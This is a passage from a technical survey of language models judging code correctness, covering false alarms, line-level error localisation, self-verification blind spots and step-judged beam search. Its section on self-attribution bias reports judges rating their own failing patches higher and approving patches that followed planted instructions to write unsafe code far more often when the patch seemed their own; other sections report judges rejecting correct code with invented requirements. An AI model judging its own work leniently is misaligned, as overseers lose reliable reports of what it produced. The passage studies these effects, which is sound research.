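A verdict on a whole program shows whether a judge notices that something is wrong, but not whether it can find the faulty line. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether judges notice errors in *counterfeits*, their term for wrong model-written programs that are not obviously broken. A counterfeit for HumanEval, for instance, had to pass at least a tenth of an extended set of tests.

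The test mixed counterfeits, which are incorrect programs that look correct, with an equal number of correct programs, so guessing would score 50 per cent. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 scored only about 60 per cent, even though they could reason before answering. They did much better on the correct programs than on the counterfeits, so most of their mistakes were accepting incorrect programs. GPT-4 scored about 80 per cent and was not biased towards either verdict.

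A second experiment suggests why the weaker models missed so many errors. Gu and colleagues removed the problem statement and asked what a program would return for a given input. When a counterfeit returned a wrong result, models other than GPT-4 often predicted the correct program's output, sometimes more often than the counterfeit's actual output. They seem to have inferred the result from what the code was meant to do. A judge that reads the 627 program for Grace and Alex in this way could see the name `alex_total`, assume the line calculates Alex's weight, and overlook the plus sign.

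How accurately a model judged counterfeits was nearly unrelated to how often it could solve the problem itself. In one case, a function was supposed to check that every opening bracket has a corresponding closing bracket, but it only compared the number of each, so it would accept `><`. GPT-3.5 judged it correct, although its own function for the task correctly required the closing bracket to come after the opening one.

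GPT-4 Turbo was the best of the eight judges that Crupi and colleagues tested, but it still made many mistakes. In Java it accepted 50 per cent of the wrong functions and rejected 28 per cent of the correct ones. In Python it accepted 35 per cent of the wrong functions and rejected 54 per cent of the correct ones. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. The results varied little across four different prompts.

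Crupi and colleagues first removed 26 Java problems because an empty function, or one that returned a fixed value such as 0, passed all the tests. If they had kept those problems, the evaluation would have counted a judge's correct rejection of such a function as a false alarm.

### Rejecting correct programs

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, looked only at false alarms. They gave three models more than 700 correct programs from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a small collection of algorithms, and asked whether each program met its requirements. The first of their three prompts asks for a yes or no, the second also asks for an explanation, and the third asks for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer is no. In all three, the model gives its verdict first.

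With the plain prompt, GPT-4o rejected 48 per cent of the correct HumanEval programs. It rejected 78 per cent when it also had to explain, and 89 per cent when it had to explain and fix. The increase was smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (22, 31 and 33 per cent) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (41, 43 and 47 per cent).

A judge that is strict with correct programs might at least catch more faulty ones. To test this, Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired each correct program with a faulty version. They also replaced the Claude model with a newer one and added two smaller open models. This table shows the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected:

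| Model and benchmark | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, HumanEval | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, MBPP | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B, HumanEval | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 |
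| Mistral Small 3.1 24B, MBPP | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MBPP | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 |

Asking for an explanation made GPT-4o and Llama much stricter but Mistral more lenient. Asking for a fix as well gave more false alarms than the plain prompt in every row, and on QuixBugs too.

The extra strictness caught a few more errors but also led the model to reject many more correct programs. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o passed 4 of the 164 faulty HumanEval programs and rejected 43 of the 164 correct ones. With the longest prompt, it passed none of the faulty programs but rejected 120 of the correct ones, which would give a developer 77 more false alarms to look into.

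Asking the model for a reason and a fix changed its verdicts, even though it wrote both after the verdict. The instruction alone can have this effect because the model reads the whole prompt before it answers.

Models may raise fewer false alarms if they analyse the code before giving a verdict. In their first study, Jin and Chen also tried two prompts that don't ask for a fix. One has the model list the requirements and then check the code against each. The other has it describe what the program should do and what the code does, then compare the two. Each prompt reduced false alarms in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. With the comparison prompt, GPT-4o rejected 15 per cent of the correct HumanEval programs, down from 48 per cent. The experiment included no faulty programs, so it is unclear whether the new prompts also let more errors through.

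The exact rates are less reliable than the direction of the change. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on HumanEval with the plain prompt was 48 per cent in the first study and 26 per cent in the second. In the second study, Jin and Chen report two sets of results for the longest prompt, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected 36 per cent of the correct HumanEval programs in the earlier set and 46 per cent in the later one. All these models are also older than the best ones available at the end of 2026.

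These judges missed far fewer errors than those of Gu and colleagues, perhaps because both the models and the faulty programs were different. For HumanEval, Jin and Chen added a bug to correct programs, whereas Gu and colleagues used counterfeits, which are a model's own failed attempts at the problem. Self-verification also has to judge failed attempts, so its miss rates may be higher than those in the 2026 study.

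### What the judges object to

Jin and Chen classified 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48 per cent, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In 14 per cent it invented a requirement, in 13 per cent it reported a boundary error (such as claiming that `<` should be `≤`), and in 12 per cent it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare, although Crupi and colleagues found that some judges rejected correct code for being inefficient.

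A model's explanation sometimes contradicts its verdict, which a reader who checks only the verdicts would miss. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to compare the two and found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's own answers. In 93 per cent of these, GPT-4o had rejected the code and then described it as correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 147 contradictions, and in 88 per cent of them it had passed the code and then described a defect.

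Variable names can also cause trouble. One problem from Xie and colleagues says that Mariah and her grandmother used 1/4 and 1/2 of a 364-yard skein of yarn, and asks how many yards they used together. Codex wrote this program, which returns the right answer, 273:

```
yarn_mariah = 1 / 4
yarn_grandma = 1 / 2
yards_per_skein = 364
total_yards = yarn_mariah + yarn_grandma
yards_used = total_yards * yards_per_skein
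```

As the judge, Codex marked this program down, apparently because of its variable names. The variable `total_yards` holds 3/4, which is a fraction of a skein, not a number of yards. Every calculation is correct, though a human reviewer might reasonably ask for a better name. Good names helped Codex write programs, and this case suggests that names also affect how it judges programs.

### How false alarms add up

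Judging every line gives a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly flags a share f of correct lines, and its mistakes on different lines are independent. Then the chance that it flags at least one line of a correct program with n lines is

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct lines, the chance that all ten lines of a correct program pass is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The judge therefore flags about 40 per cent of correct ten-line programs, compared with 23 per cent of correct five-line programs and 64 per cent of correct twenty-line programs. To flag no more than 5 per cent of correct ten-line programs, it could wrongly flag only about one correct line in 200.

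In practice, false alarms are probably not independent. A judge that has misunderstood the question is likely to flag several lines of the same program, which concentrates its false alarms in fewer programs. The share of correct ten-line programs with at least one false alarm must be between 5 per cent, if a false alarm on one line always came with false alarms on all the others, and 50 per cent, if no program ever had more than one.

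The number of false alarms also depends on how many programs are correct. Take 100 programs of ten lines, of which 80 are correct and 20 have one faulty line. Suppose the judge catches a faulty line 60 per cent of the time, wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct lines, and makes its mistakes independently. It will flag about 32 of the correct programs and 15 of the faulty ones, so two thirds of the programs it flags are correct. In 3 of those 15 faulty programs, it will miss the actual error and flag only correct lines. Those 3 would still count as successes in a test that scores only the verdict on the whole program.

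Models from 2026 differ widely in how often they reject correct steps. In Kohli and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4-mini rejected 44 per cent of correct steps and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rejected 1 per cent. If mistakes were independent, a judge with the higher rate would reject at least one step in almost every correct ten-step solution, and a judge with the lower rate would do so in about 10 per cent of them.

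Judging steps separately doesn't always lead to more false alarms, because the model may judge each step more accurately when it looks at one at a time. The larger model in *Learning to Check*, for example, passed more correct solutions when it judged each step separately.

### Errors that fit on one line

Even a very accurate judge can report only what its labels can express. Marking a line incorrect works well for three kinds of error:

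- **A wrong operator or operand**, such as the plus sign in Alex's weight.
- **A misread quantity**, such as a line that sets the price to 4 dollars when the question says 7.
- **The wrong variable returned**, such as the full area of the torn paper instead of the remaining area.

In each case, one line is wrong and changing it fixes the program. A model can still mark the wrong line, as Codex partly did with the 627 program when it gave the last line a lower score than GPT-4 did. Xie and colleagues observe that Codex's correctness scores generally take earlier mistakes into account, although most of their exemplars mark a line as correct if the only mistake is in an earlier line. GPT-4 located the error better, but its scores for the faulty line varied so much that a single try might have missed it.

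A model that rightly rejects a faulty program may still misidentify the bug. In the 2026 study, Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to compare the judges' explanations for correctly rejected programs with the known bugs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet described the symptom correctly for more than 90 per cent of these programs, though the description was often only that the output would be wrong. It identified the right type of bug for 65 per cent of the HumanEval programs and 58 per cent of the QuixBugs ones. GPT-4o did so for 59 and 58 per cent, respectively. Across all five models, 46 per cent of the explanations for wrong-operator bugs gave a different type of bug.

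One of these programs counts the digits of a number by removing them one by one. Its loop should stop when the number reaches 0 but stops at 12 instead. The judge correctly identified that the loop ended too early and that the count would be wrong, but it attributed the error to missing digit-counting logic rather than a single wrong value. A label on the loop's condition would still have marked the right place.

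### Errors with no line of their own

A missing statement has no line to mark, so Xie and colleagues mark the line after the gap. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States*, use the same rule when they delete a line from a program to create an error. The marked line may itself be correct, so anyone who tries to repair it would be changing a line that doesn't contain the error. The rule also fails when the missing statement belongs at the end of the program, because no line follows it.

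A judge given the program only up to the current line can't determine whether a missing step will appear later. The omission is certain only when a later line uses a value that should already have been corrected, or when the program ends.

A written reason can describe an omission even when a label can't, so a developer who keeps only the labels may lose the description of what is missing. In Jin and Chen's comparison of explanations with known bugs, missing logic was the type that the judges named correctly most often, 81 per cent of the time. This may be partly because the judges overuse that description, as in the case of the digit counter.

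Some errors are spread over several lines. Xiao and colleagues sorted their Java files by the number of faulty lines. The table shows the chance, in per cent, that at least one of ten tries named exactly the right lines in the short programs:

| Faulty lines | Files | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 77.0 | 60.5 |
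| 2 | 40 | 47.5 | 32.4 | 59.3 | 49.2 |
| 3 | 13 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 46.2 | 30.8 |
| 4 or more | 8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 47.1 | 47.1 |

Accuracy falls steeply at three faulty lines. For most of the models it recovers at four or more, but that group has only eight files. It does not recover in the real projects. Even with bug reports and ten tries, the chance of success there was between 20 and 46 per cent for files with one faulty line, between 8 and 12 per cent for two, and below 5 per cent for three or more.

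Exact matching overstates this decline for someone reading the marks, since finding two faulty lines out of three is still useful. But the decline matters for repair, because correcting only some of the faulty lines usually leaves the program wrong. In the exemplar about the two trains, adding the trains' lengths to the distance still leaves the speeds in the wrong units.

The hardest case is a program whose whole method is wrong. The function that only compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets counts and compares them correctly. A judge could mark the line that returns the result as wrong, but changing that line alone would not help much, because the counts don't record the order of the brackets. The fitting label, "this plan doesn't solve the problem", applies to the whole program.

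### How common each kind is

The proportions of different kinds of error vary a great deal with the source of the errors. In Wei and colleagues' sample of wrong solutions from LaMDA, about three quarters either lacked a step or needed substantial rewriting, and neither fault is easy to assign to a single line. But LaMDA was a weak model by later standards, and it was writing prose rather than code.

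Bugs that people add to working programs are much more often confined to a single line. In HumanEval-Java, 63 per cent of the files have only one faulty line. The real bugs in Defects4J fall between the two, with one faulty line in 46 per cent of the files and three or more in 35 per cent.

The closest figures for programs that models write to answer questions come from *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. In nearly half of its failures, the only fault was a wrong value in a variable, which is usually an error in a particular line. Most of the others involved a wrong computation, which could be anything from one wrong operator to a mistaken method.

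Gu and colleagues found that most counterfeits have one of three faults: a mistake in designing or implementing the algorithm, a detail of the task that the program misinterprets or ignores, or a failure to handle unusual inputs. They don't report how common each fault is. The third is often a missing check, such as one for an empty list, so no line of the program contains it. The judge has to identify the unusual input before it can detect that the program doesn't handle it.

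Testing on programs that each have one added bug is likely to overstate how useful line labels are, because most of these bugs are the kind that are easiest to mark with line labels.

### Reading the model's internal signals

Another approach uses the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token, instead of a written judgement. A small separate program learns from labelled examples which patterns tend to go with faulty code. Huang and colleagues trained such a detector to pick out the faulty lines of wrong programs, and found that a little over a hundred labelled pieces of code could be enough. A detector trained only on Python labels also worked on Java. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, found that activations were a good guide to whether a whole program was correct. In the best setting, a detector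 given one correct and one wrong program ranked the correct one higher about 90 per cent of the time. Judging single lines in a mixture of correct and wrong programs was much harder. When the program was known to be wrong, the detector's three most suspicious lines included a faulty one in 81 per cent of cases, again in the best setting. Klassert therefore proposes checking the whole program first and ranking lines only if it looks wrong, which would also limit the build-up of false alarms. Unlike a written judgement, this method needs access to the model's internals and a set of labelled errors, and it gives no reason for the lines it picks.

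## Judging one's own code compared with judging someone else's

Most of the error rates above come from judges reading code that a person or another model wrote. A model judging its own program may miss more errors, for two reasons.

A model that checks its own code may repeat the misreading that caused an error. If Codex misread "2 pounds less than 4 times Grace's weight" and added 2, it may misread the phrase the same way when it checks the line, and accept the plus sign. The model may also judge the code less strictly because it wrote it, and pass an error that it would have caught in someone else's program.

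An experiment can separate leniency toward one's own code from other causes of missed errors by keeping the program the same and changing only its apparent author. If the verdicts change, the cause is leniency. If the judge misses an error regardless of the apparent author, it has either misread the task or lacks the skill to find the error.

### Repeating a misreading

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, hoping the versions won't all fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way, and a model that checks its own program has exactly the same training as the writer.

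*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 12 language models as checkers of their own and each other's solutions. The models leaned towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves and from other models in the same family. Leniency towards one's own text can't fully explain this, because the bias extended to solutions the judge hadn't written. Checks across families helped less when the two models' solutions were more alike. Strong reasoning models gained least from self-verification and most from verification across families.

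### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether a model's response to an error depends on who appears to have written it. Chat models read a conversation as turns labelled as the user's or the model's, and Tsui inserted the same error in one or the other. In Tsui's example, the error is answering 3 when asked what 1 + 1 is. The model corrected this answer when the user's message contained it along with the question, but not when it was placed at the start of the model's own turn for the model to continue.

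Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer. A blind spot of 0 means that the position makes no difference, and 1 means that the model never recovers from the error in its own turn.

The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 GSM8K problems with an error added to the worked solution, and 448 harder maths problems with real errors from model-written solutions. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open non-reasoning models. For the two closed models tested, it averaged 52.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

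Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3 per cent, to roughly 7 per cent. This table shows their average accuracy in per cent:

| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| GSM8K | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder maths | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

"But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could therefore correct most of these errors but usually didn't. Because every problem contained an error, the test can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

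The results bear on code only indirectly. Tsui tested the models on arithmetic, maths and, in an extra test, logic puzzles, but not on programs. The models were also not told to check anything and just continued writing, whereas a line-by-line judge is asked directly about each line, which might have some of the same effect as "Wait".

The errors were also not the models' own. When Tsui took errors that small models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. The errors they still missed may come from misreadings or a lack of knowledge, which would make leniency towards their own work the smaller problem for these models.

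### Testing a mathematical explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to explain the blind spot mathematically. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state, hₜ, at token t. The matrix Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ describes how a disturbance at one token carries over to the next, and the product of these matrices describes its effect over T tokens:

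F = J₁ × J₂ × … × J_T

The *spectral radius* of F, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, a disturbance dies away under repeated application of F, and if ρ is above 1, some disturbances grow. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ ≥ 1, because its own error then never fades and distorts the state it would need to notice the error. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction exactly when its relative effect on the state, κ, is greater than

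κ* = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The first claim doesn't fit the experiment it is meant to explain. In the proof, the model's own error is a disturbance to its internal state, while someone else's error is ordinary text. In Tsui's benchmark, both errors are inserted as ordinary text with identical wording. They differ only in their labels and their place in the conversation, and the proof includes neither factor.

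The proof of the second claim leads to the opposite result. Petrova and Vejsiu assume that the added word raises the largest eigenvalue from ρ to ρ + κ(1 + ρ), and they require the new value to be below 1. Solving for κ gives κ < κ*, so the word's effect would have to be smaller than the threshold. They then reverse the inequality with a remark about the worst case, but the reversal doesn't follow from the algebra.

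The threshold is also no use for the models it is meant for. Petrova and Vejsiu estimate that ρ is 1.31 for Llama-3-8B, which makes κ* about −0.13. Any word would exceed that, even one with no effect. The threshold is positive only when ρ is below 1, and by their first claim such a model has no blind spot to correct. Their own check of "Wait" uses ρ = 0.95, which is below 1.

Their data don't support the theory. They report a blind-spot rate of 64.5 per cent for their four text models without any correction method, but their figures for the individual models (64.2, 61.5, 9.8 and 7.4) average 35.7. The 64.5 matches Tsui's average for a different set of 14 models, and their 6.9 per cent for "Wait" equals 64.5 reduced by Tsui's 89.3 per cent, so these matches can't count as independent confirmation.

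Tsui's explanation is simpler and has better support. People who write training answers usually write polished ones, so models are trained on few examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake. In five common collections of training answers, the typical answer contained no words such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections, its blind spot shrank by 76 per cent. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot.

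### Rating one's own patches

That might suggest that the problem has gone away with newer models, but a different experiment found leniency in reasoning models too. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to fix issues from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs and requests from open-source projects, and then to rate the correctness of the fix, called a patch. The project's tests showed which patches really worked. The model rated the same kind of patch in three settings:

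- **New context.** The patch appears in a user's message in a new conversation.
- **Same turn.** The model writes the patch and rates it in a single answer.
- **Previous turn.** The patch appears as the model's earlier answer, and the user then asks for a rating.

Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones, using the chance that a random working patch gets a higher rating than a random failing one (the AUROC). It was 0.99 in a new context, 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 in the previous turn. The model raised its ratings mainly for failing patches, which are the ones a judge needs to catch. (The paper is inconsistent about which model this was. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but the caption of the matching plot has GPT-5 judging its own code.)

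The judge could nearly always tell good patches from bad in a new context, so a misreading can't explain the drop. The drop may be larger or smaller on other tasks, though, because the judge's score of 0.99 is far higher than those of code judges in most other studies.

Leniency also affected decisions about security. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code with instructions to write unsafe code, and kept the patches in which the model followed them. In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch seemed to be its own. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more did not consistently change its leniency when it rated the security of code.

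When Khullar and colleagues put other models' patches in the judge's own turn, as if it had written them, the AUROC for correctness stayed at 0.99. For code, the bias appeared mostly when the model really had written the patch. A test on other authors' code therefore overstates how well a model judges its own. A developer who tests a judge on a ready-made set of faulty programs would measure an AUROC of 0.99, but get about 0.9 when the judge rates its own code. A pass mark chosen from that test would also let through more bad patches than expected, because the judge rates its own failures higher.

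This seems to conflict with Tsui's results, where text from elsewhere was enough to produce a large blind spot. The results may differ because Khullar and colleagues asked the model for a rating. Asking directly could remove much of the effect of the turn's label and leave only the effect of the model having written the text.

Xie and colleagues' prompt is closest to the new-context setting, because Codex had no chat turns. But a developer who adds "now check each line" to the end of a coding conversation creates the previous-turn setting.

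### Judging without knowing the author

If a model's leniency toward its own code depends on where the code appears, it should mostly disappear when the model sees its own and others' programs in the same neutral format. In *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026) had four older open models write C programs for 89 simple tasks. Each model then judged all 356 programs without being told which model had written them.

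The judges showed no preference for their own code, though two of them could hardly have shown one, because Gemma 7B answered "yes, correct" to nearly everything and Llama 3 8B answered "no" to nearly everything. The other two were more useful but still lenient. Llama 3 70B correctly judged 65 per cent of its own programs and 64 to 67 per cent of the other models' programs.

Overall accuracy can still hide a difference in how often a model misses faulty programs. The published precision and recall figures imply that Llama 3 70B judged 24 of its own 31 faulty programs correct (77 per cent), but only 71 of the other models' 124 (57 per cent). The faults in its own programs were probably harder to spot, as is likely whenever a stronger model makes fewer obvious mistakes. Mixtral judged 27 of the same 31 programs correct, which suggests that the gap isn't due to Llama 3 70B being lenient with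 its own code.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge may score its own answers higher than other models' answers because they are better. Detecting bias therefore requires comparing each score with an independent measure of quality. For code, Crupi and colleagues subtract the test result (1 or 0) from the verdict (1 or 0) and average the differences. An average of zero doesn't show that the judge is accurate, because accepting wrong code (+1) and rejecting correct code (−1) cancel out.

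A judge may also favour code that shares features with its own. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models chose between two solutions to MBPP tasks without knowing which model had written each. Claude Haiku picked its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2 per cent of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also preferred Claude's, 63.4 and 64.2 per cent of the time. Much of the remaining gap came from a preference for documented code. When only one solution had a docstring, a written description at the top of a function, Claude picked that one 84 per cent of the time. DeepSeek, whose own code is terse, preferred the other model's solution in every pairing. After the researchers put all the code into a standard form, no judge showed a significant preference for its own.

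### A fresh context

The easiest remedy is to move the program to a new conversation before asking the model to judge its lines. In Khullar and colleagues' test, this alone brought the AUROC back up from about 0.9 to 0.99.

A second study gives weaker support. Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a third of them Python code, and had the same model look for them. A review in a new session had an F1 score of 28.6, not significantly different from the 27.1 for one review in the original session. It did clearly better than a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7. On code alone, the new-session review scored 40.7 and the single review in the original session scored 37.0.

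The first version of Song's paper reported a clear advantage over the single review too. Song later excluded one of that condition's three runs, because most of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and the advantage disappeared. The reviews in new sessions were also in English, while those in the original session were in Korean. Since Song planted the errors, the study provides little evidence about errors that a model makes through its own misreading.

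When a model judges lines of code in a new context, that context has to include the problem. Song's new sessions were given only the finished work. That would not be enough to find the error in the 627 program, which is wrong only as an answer to its question.

### Neutral wording

Telling a judge who wrote the code has little effect on its own. When Khullar and colleagues told a judge in a new context that it had written the patch, or that another model had, its average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of 10. A developer can therefore leave out "you wrote this", but adding "another model wrote this" is unlikely to make up for leaving the program in the model's own turn.

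### A different judge

A model that misreads a problem may misread it again in a fresh context. A different model might not, but it also has to be good enough to review the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then review their own and each other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft in a neutral prompt, could not run the code, and returned a final program.

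| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before (%) | Passed after (%) | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6 | 89.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6 | 84.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4 | 82.8 | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably, so self-review can help. Claude improved them by a further 6 problems, but GPT-5.5 made Claude's drafts worse. Using a different model as the reviewer therefore doesn't explain the gain by itself. Claude, the stronger model, was the better reviewer, and its own drafts didn't benefit from review. These figures combine judging with rewriting, so they don't show whether GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected Claude's programs or just broke them while trying to improve them.

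A stronger or different model cannot find an error if the prompt lacks the information needed to see it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested reviewer models from several families on bugs that broke a convention of the field but looked correct as code. When the convention was not stated, detection rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the bug and the model. For such bugs, stating the convention is a better remedy than changing the reviewer model.

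### Several judgements

Combining several judgements helps to the extent that their mistakes are independent. Suppose two judges each miss 40 per cent of faulty lines and wrongly flag 5 per cent of correct ones, and a developer looks at every line that either flags. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 16 per cent of faulty lines (0.4 × 0.4), but false alarms rise to almost 10 per cent of correct lines. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they still miss 40 per cent of faulty lines. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) notes that pooling independent readers' findings in human inspections could also raise more false alarms.

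Asking the same model again gives the least independent judgement, since it may repeat its mistakes, as GPT-4.1 mini did with the Java bugs. Judges from different families should share fewer mistakes, though the Knight and Leveson experiment is a reason not to multiply their miss rates together. Partial independence can still be worthwhile. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, later work by Hatton showed that several versions of a program can make a system more reliable even when their failures are correlated.

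## Using the judgements to choose between candidate programs

A model can use line judgements to decide how to continue a program, as well as to check a finished one. In Xie and colleagues' method, Codex proposes several versions of the next line, judges each one, and continues from the most promising partial programs.

### The search, step by step

The method is a form of *beam search*, which builds several candidate texts side by side and keeps dropping the weakest. With Codex, Xie and colleagues kept five partial programs at a time and repeated four steps for every new line:

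1. **Propose.** Codex samples 16 possible next lines for each partial program, which gives up to 80 longer ones.
2. **Judge.** Codex answers the lettered question about each new line.
3. **Score.** The software combines the judgement with the probability Codex gave the line when writing it.
4. **Keep.** Five of the candidates go on to the next round.

The search stops after 16 lines at most, and the interpreter then runs the best program.

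The score for sₜ, the t-th line of the program, has two parts: the correctness score C(sₜ), which is the probability that the judge answers (A), and the generation probability P(sₜ). The combined score of a partial program multiplies the two over all its lines:

E = P(s₁)^λ × C(s₁)^(1−λ) × P(s₂)^λ × C(s₂)^(1−λ) × …

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues set it to 0.5 throughout, so each line multiplies the program's score by the square root of P × C. This factor is never greater than 1, so when a doubtful line lowers the score, later lines cannot raise it again.

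Suppose the search has written `grace_weight = 125` and is comparing two candidates for the next line. The probabilities here are invented:

| Next line | P | C | Line's contribution at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `alex_weight = 4 * grace_weight + 2` | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| `alex_weight = 4 * grace_weight - 2` | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.60 |

Generation probability alone would rank the wrong line first. Including the judgement reverses the order, and with these numbers the wrong line would win only if λ were above about 0.73.

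The formula does not adjust for length. A program with more lines has more factors below 1 in its product, so it tends to score lower than an equally sound program that does the same work in fewer lines.

### Choosing with some randomness

To get a single program, Xie and colleagues always keep the five candidates with the highest scores. They also tried a version that produces many programs and takes a vote on the answers, which works better if the programs differ. In that version, the software draws the five survivors at random, without replacement, and a candidate's chance of being drawn depends on its score:

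probability of keeping a candidate ∝ exp(E / τ)

The temperature τ controls how much the scores matter. If the software sampled one of the two lines in the example, it would pick the higher-scoring one 59 per cent of the time at τ = 0.5 and 85 per cent at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches 0, the method becomes ordinary beam search.

Xie and colleagues halve τ after each line to stop the effects of random choices from accumulating. Halving is also useful because E is a product of numbers below 1, so E and the differences between candidates shrink as the program grows. If the same two lines were candidates for the fifth line of a program whose first four lines had each contributed 0.6, the better one would have a 51 per cent chance of being chosen with a constant τ of 0.5. After four halvings, the chance would be 67 per cent.

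The search can choose only among the lines that Codex proposes. Xie and colleagues prove that this restriction changes a candidate's probability by at most about r²/M, compared with drawing from every possible partial program. Here M is the number of candidates and r is the ratio between the largest and smallest possible values of exp(E/τ). Because E can be anywhere between 0 and 1, r can be as large as e^(1/τ). With 80 candidates and τ = 0.5, the limit is then about 0.68, which is weak because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

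### Results with Codex

On GSM8K, the search raised Codex's score for a single program from 72.0 to 80.2 per cent. When Codex reasoned in prose instead, the score rose from 65.6 to 71.9 per cent. On the ASDiv word problems, the score for programs rose from 79.6 to 84.9 per cent. The search made almost no difference on object counting, where Codex already scored 96.7 per cent. Xie and colleagues point out that a confident model generates very similar lines each time, which leaves the judge little to choose from.

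The gains on GSM8K were larger for longer programs. The last column below, calculated from the published scores, is the share of the original errors that the search removed:

| Steps in the program | Problems | Without search (%) | With search (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (under 7) | 437 | 85.8 | 91.3 | 5.5 | 39 |
| Medium | 524 | 74.8 | 82.6 | 7.8 | 31 |
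| Long (9 or more) | 358 | 72.9 | 82.6 | 9.8 | 36 |

The search removed about a third of the errors at every length, so long programs may have gained more just because they had more errors to remove. Xie and colleagues instead take the larger gain as a sign that judging each step matters more in long chains, where errors have more time to build up.

These figures also don't seem to come from the single-program version. The scores with search average 85.5 per cent over all the problems, which is the figure Xie and colleagues report for the version with a vote. The scores without search average 77.9 per cent, which matches neither PAL's 72.0 for one program nor its 80.4 with a vote.

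### The cost

The search did about as well on GSM8K as a plain vote over 40 PAL programs (80.4 per cent), but used nearly four times as many tokens, 27,700 per problem against 7,400. The vote was therefore more efficient for word problems with Codex. The search's one advantage is that it produces a single program without needing answers that can be tallied.

Combining the search with a vote gave the best score, 85.5 per cent, but took 550,000 tokens per problem. The same number of tokens would generate roughly 3,000 ordinary programs, and Xie and colleagues don't report how well a vote over that many would do. Using a better model was a simpler way to raise the score. In the same paper, GPT-4 scored 92.0 per cent with a single chain of thought.

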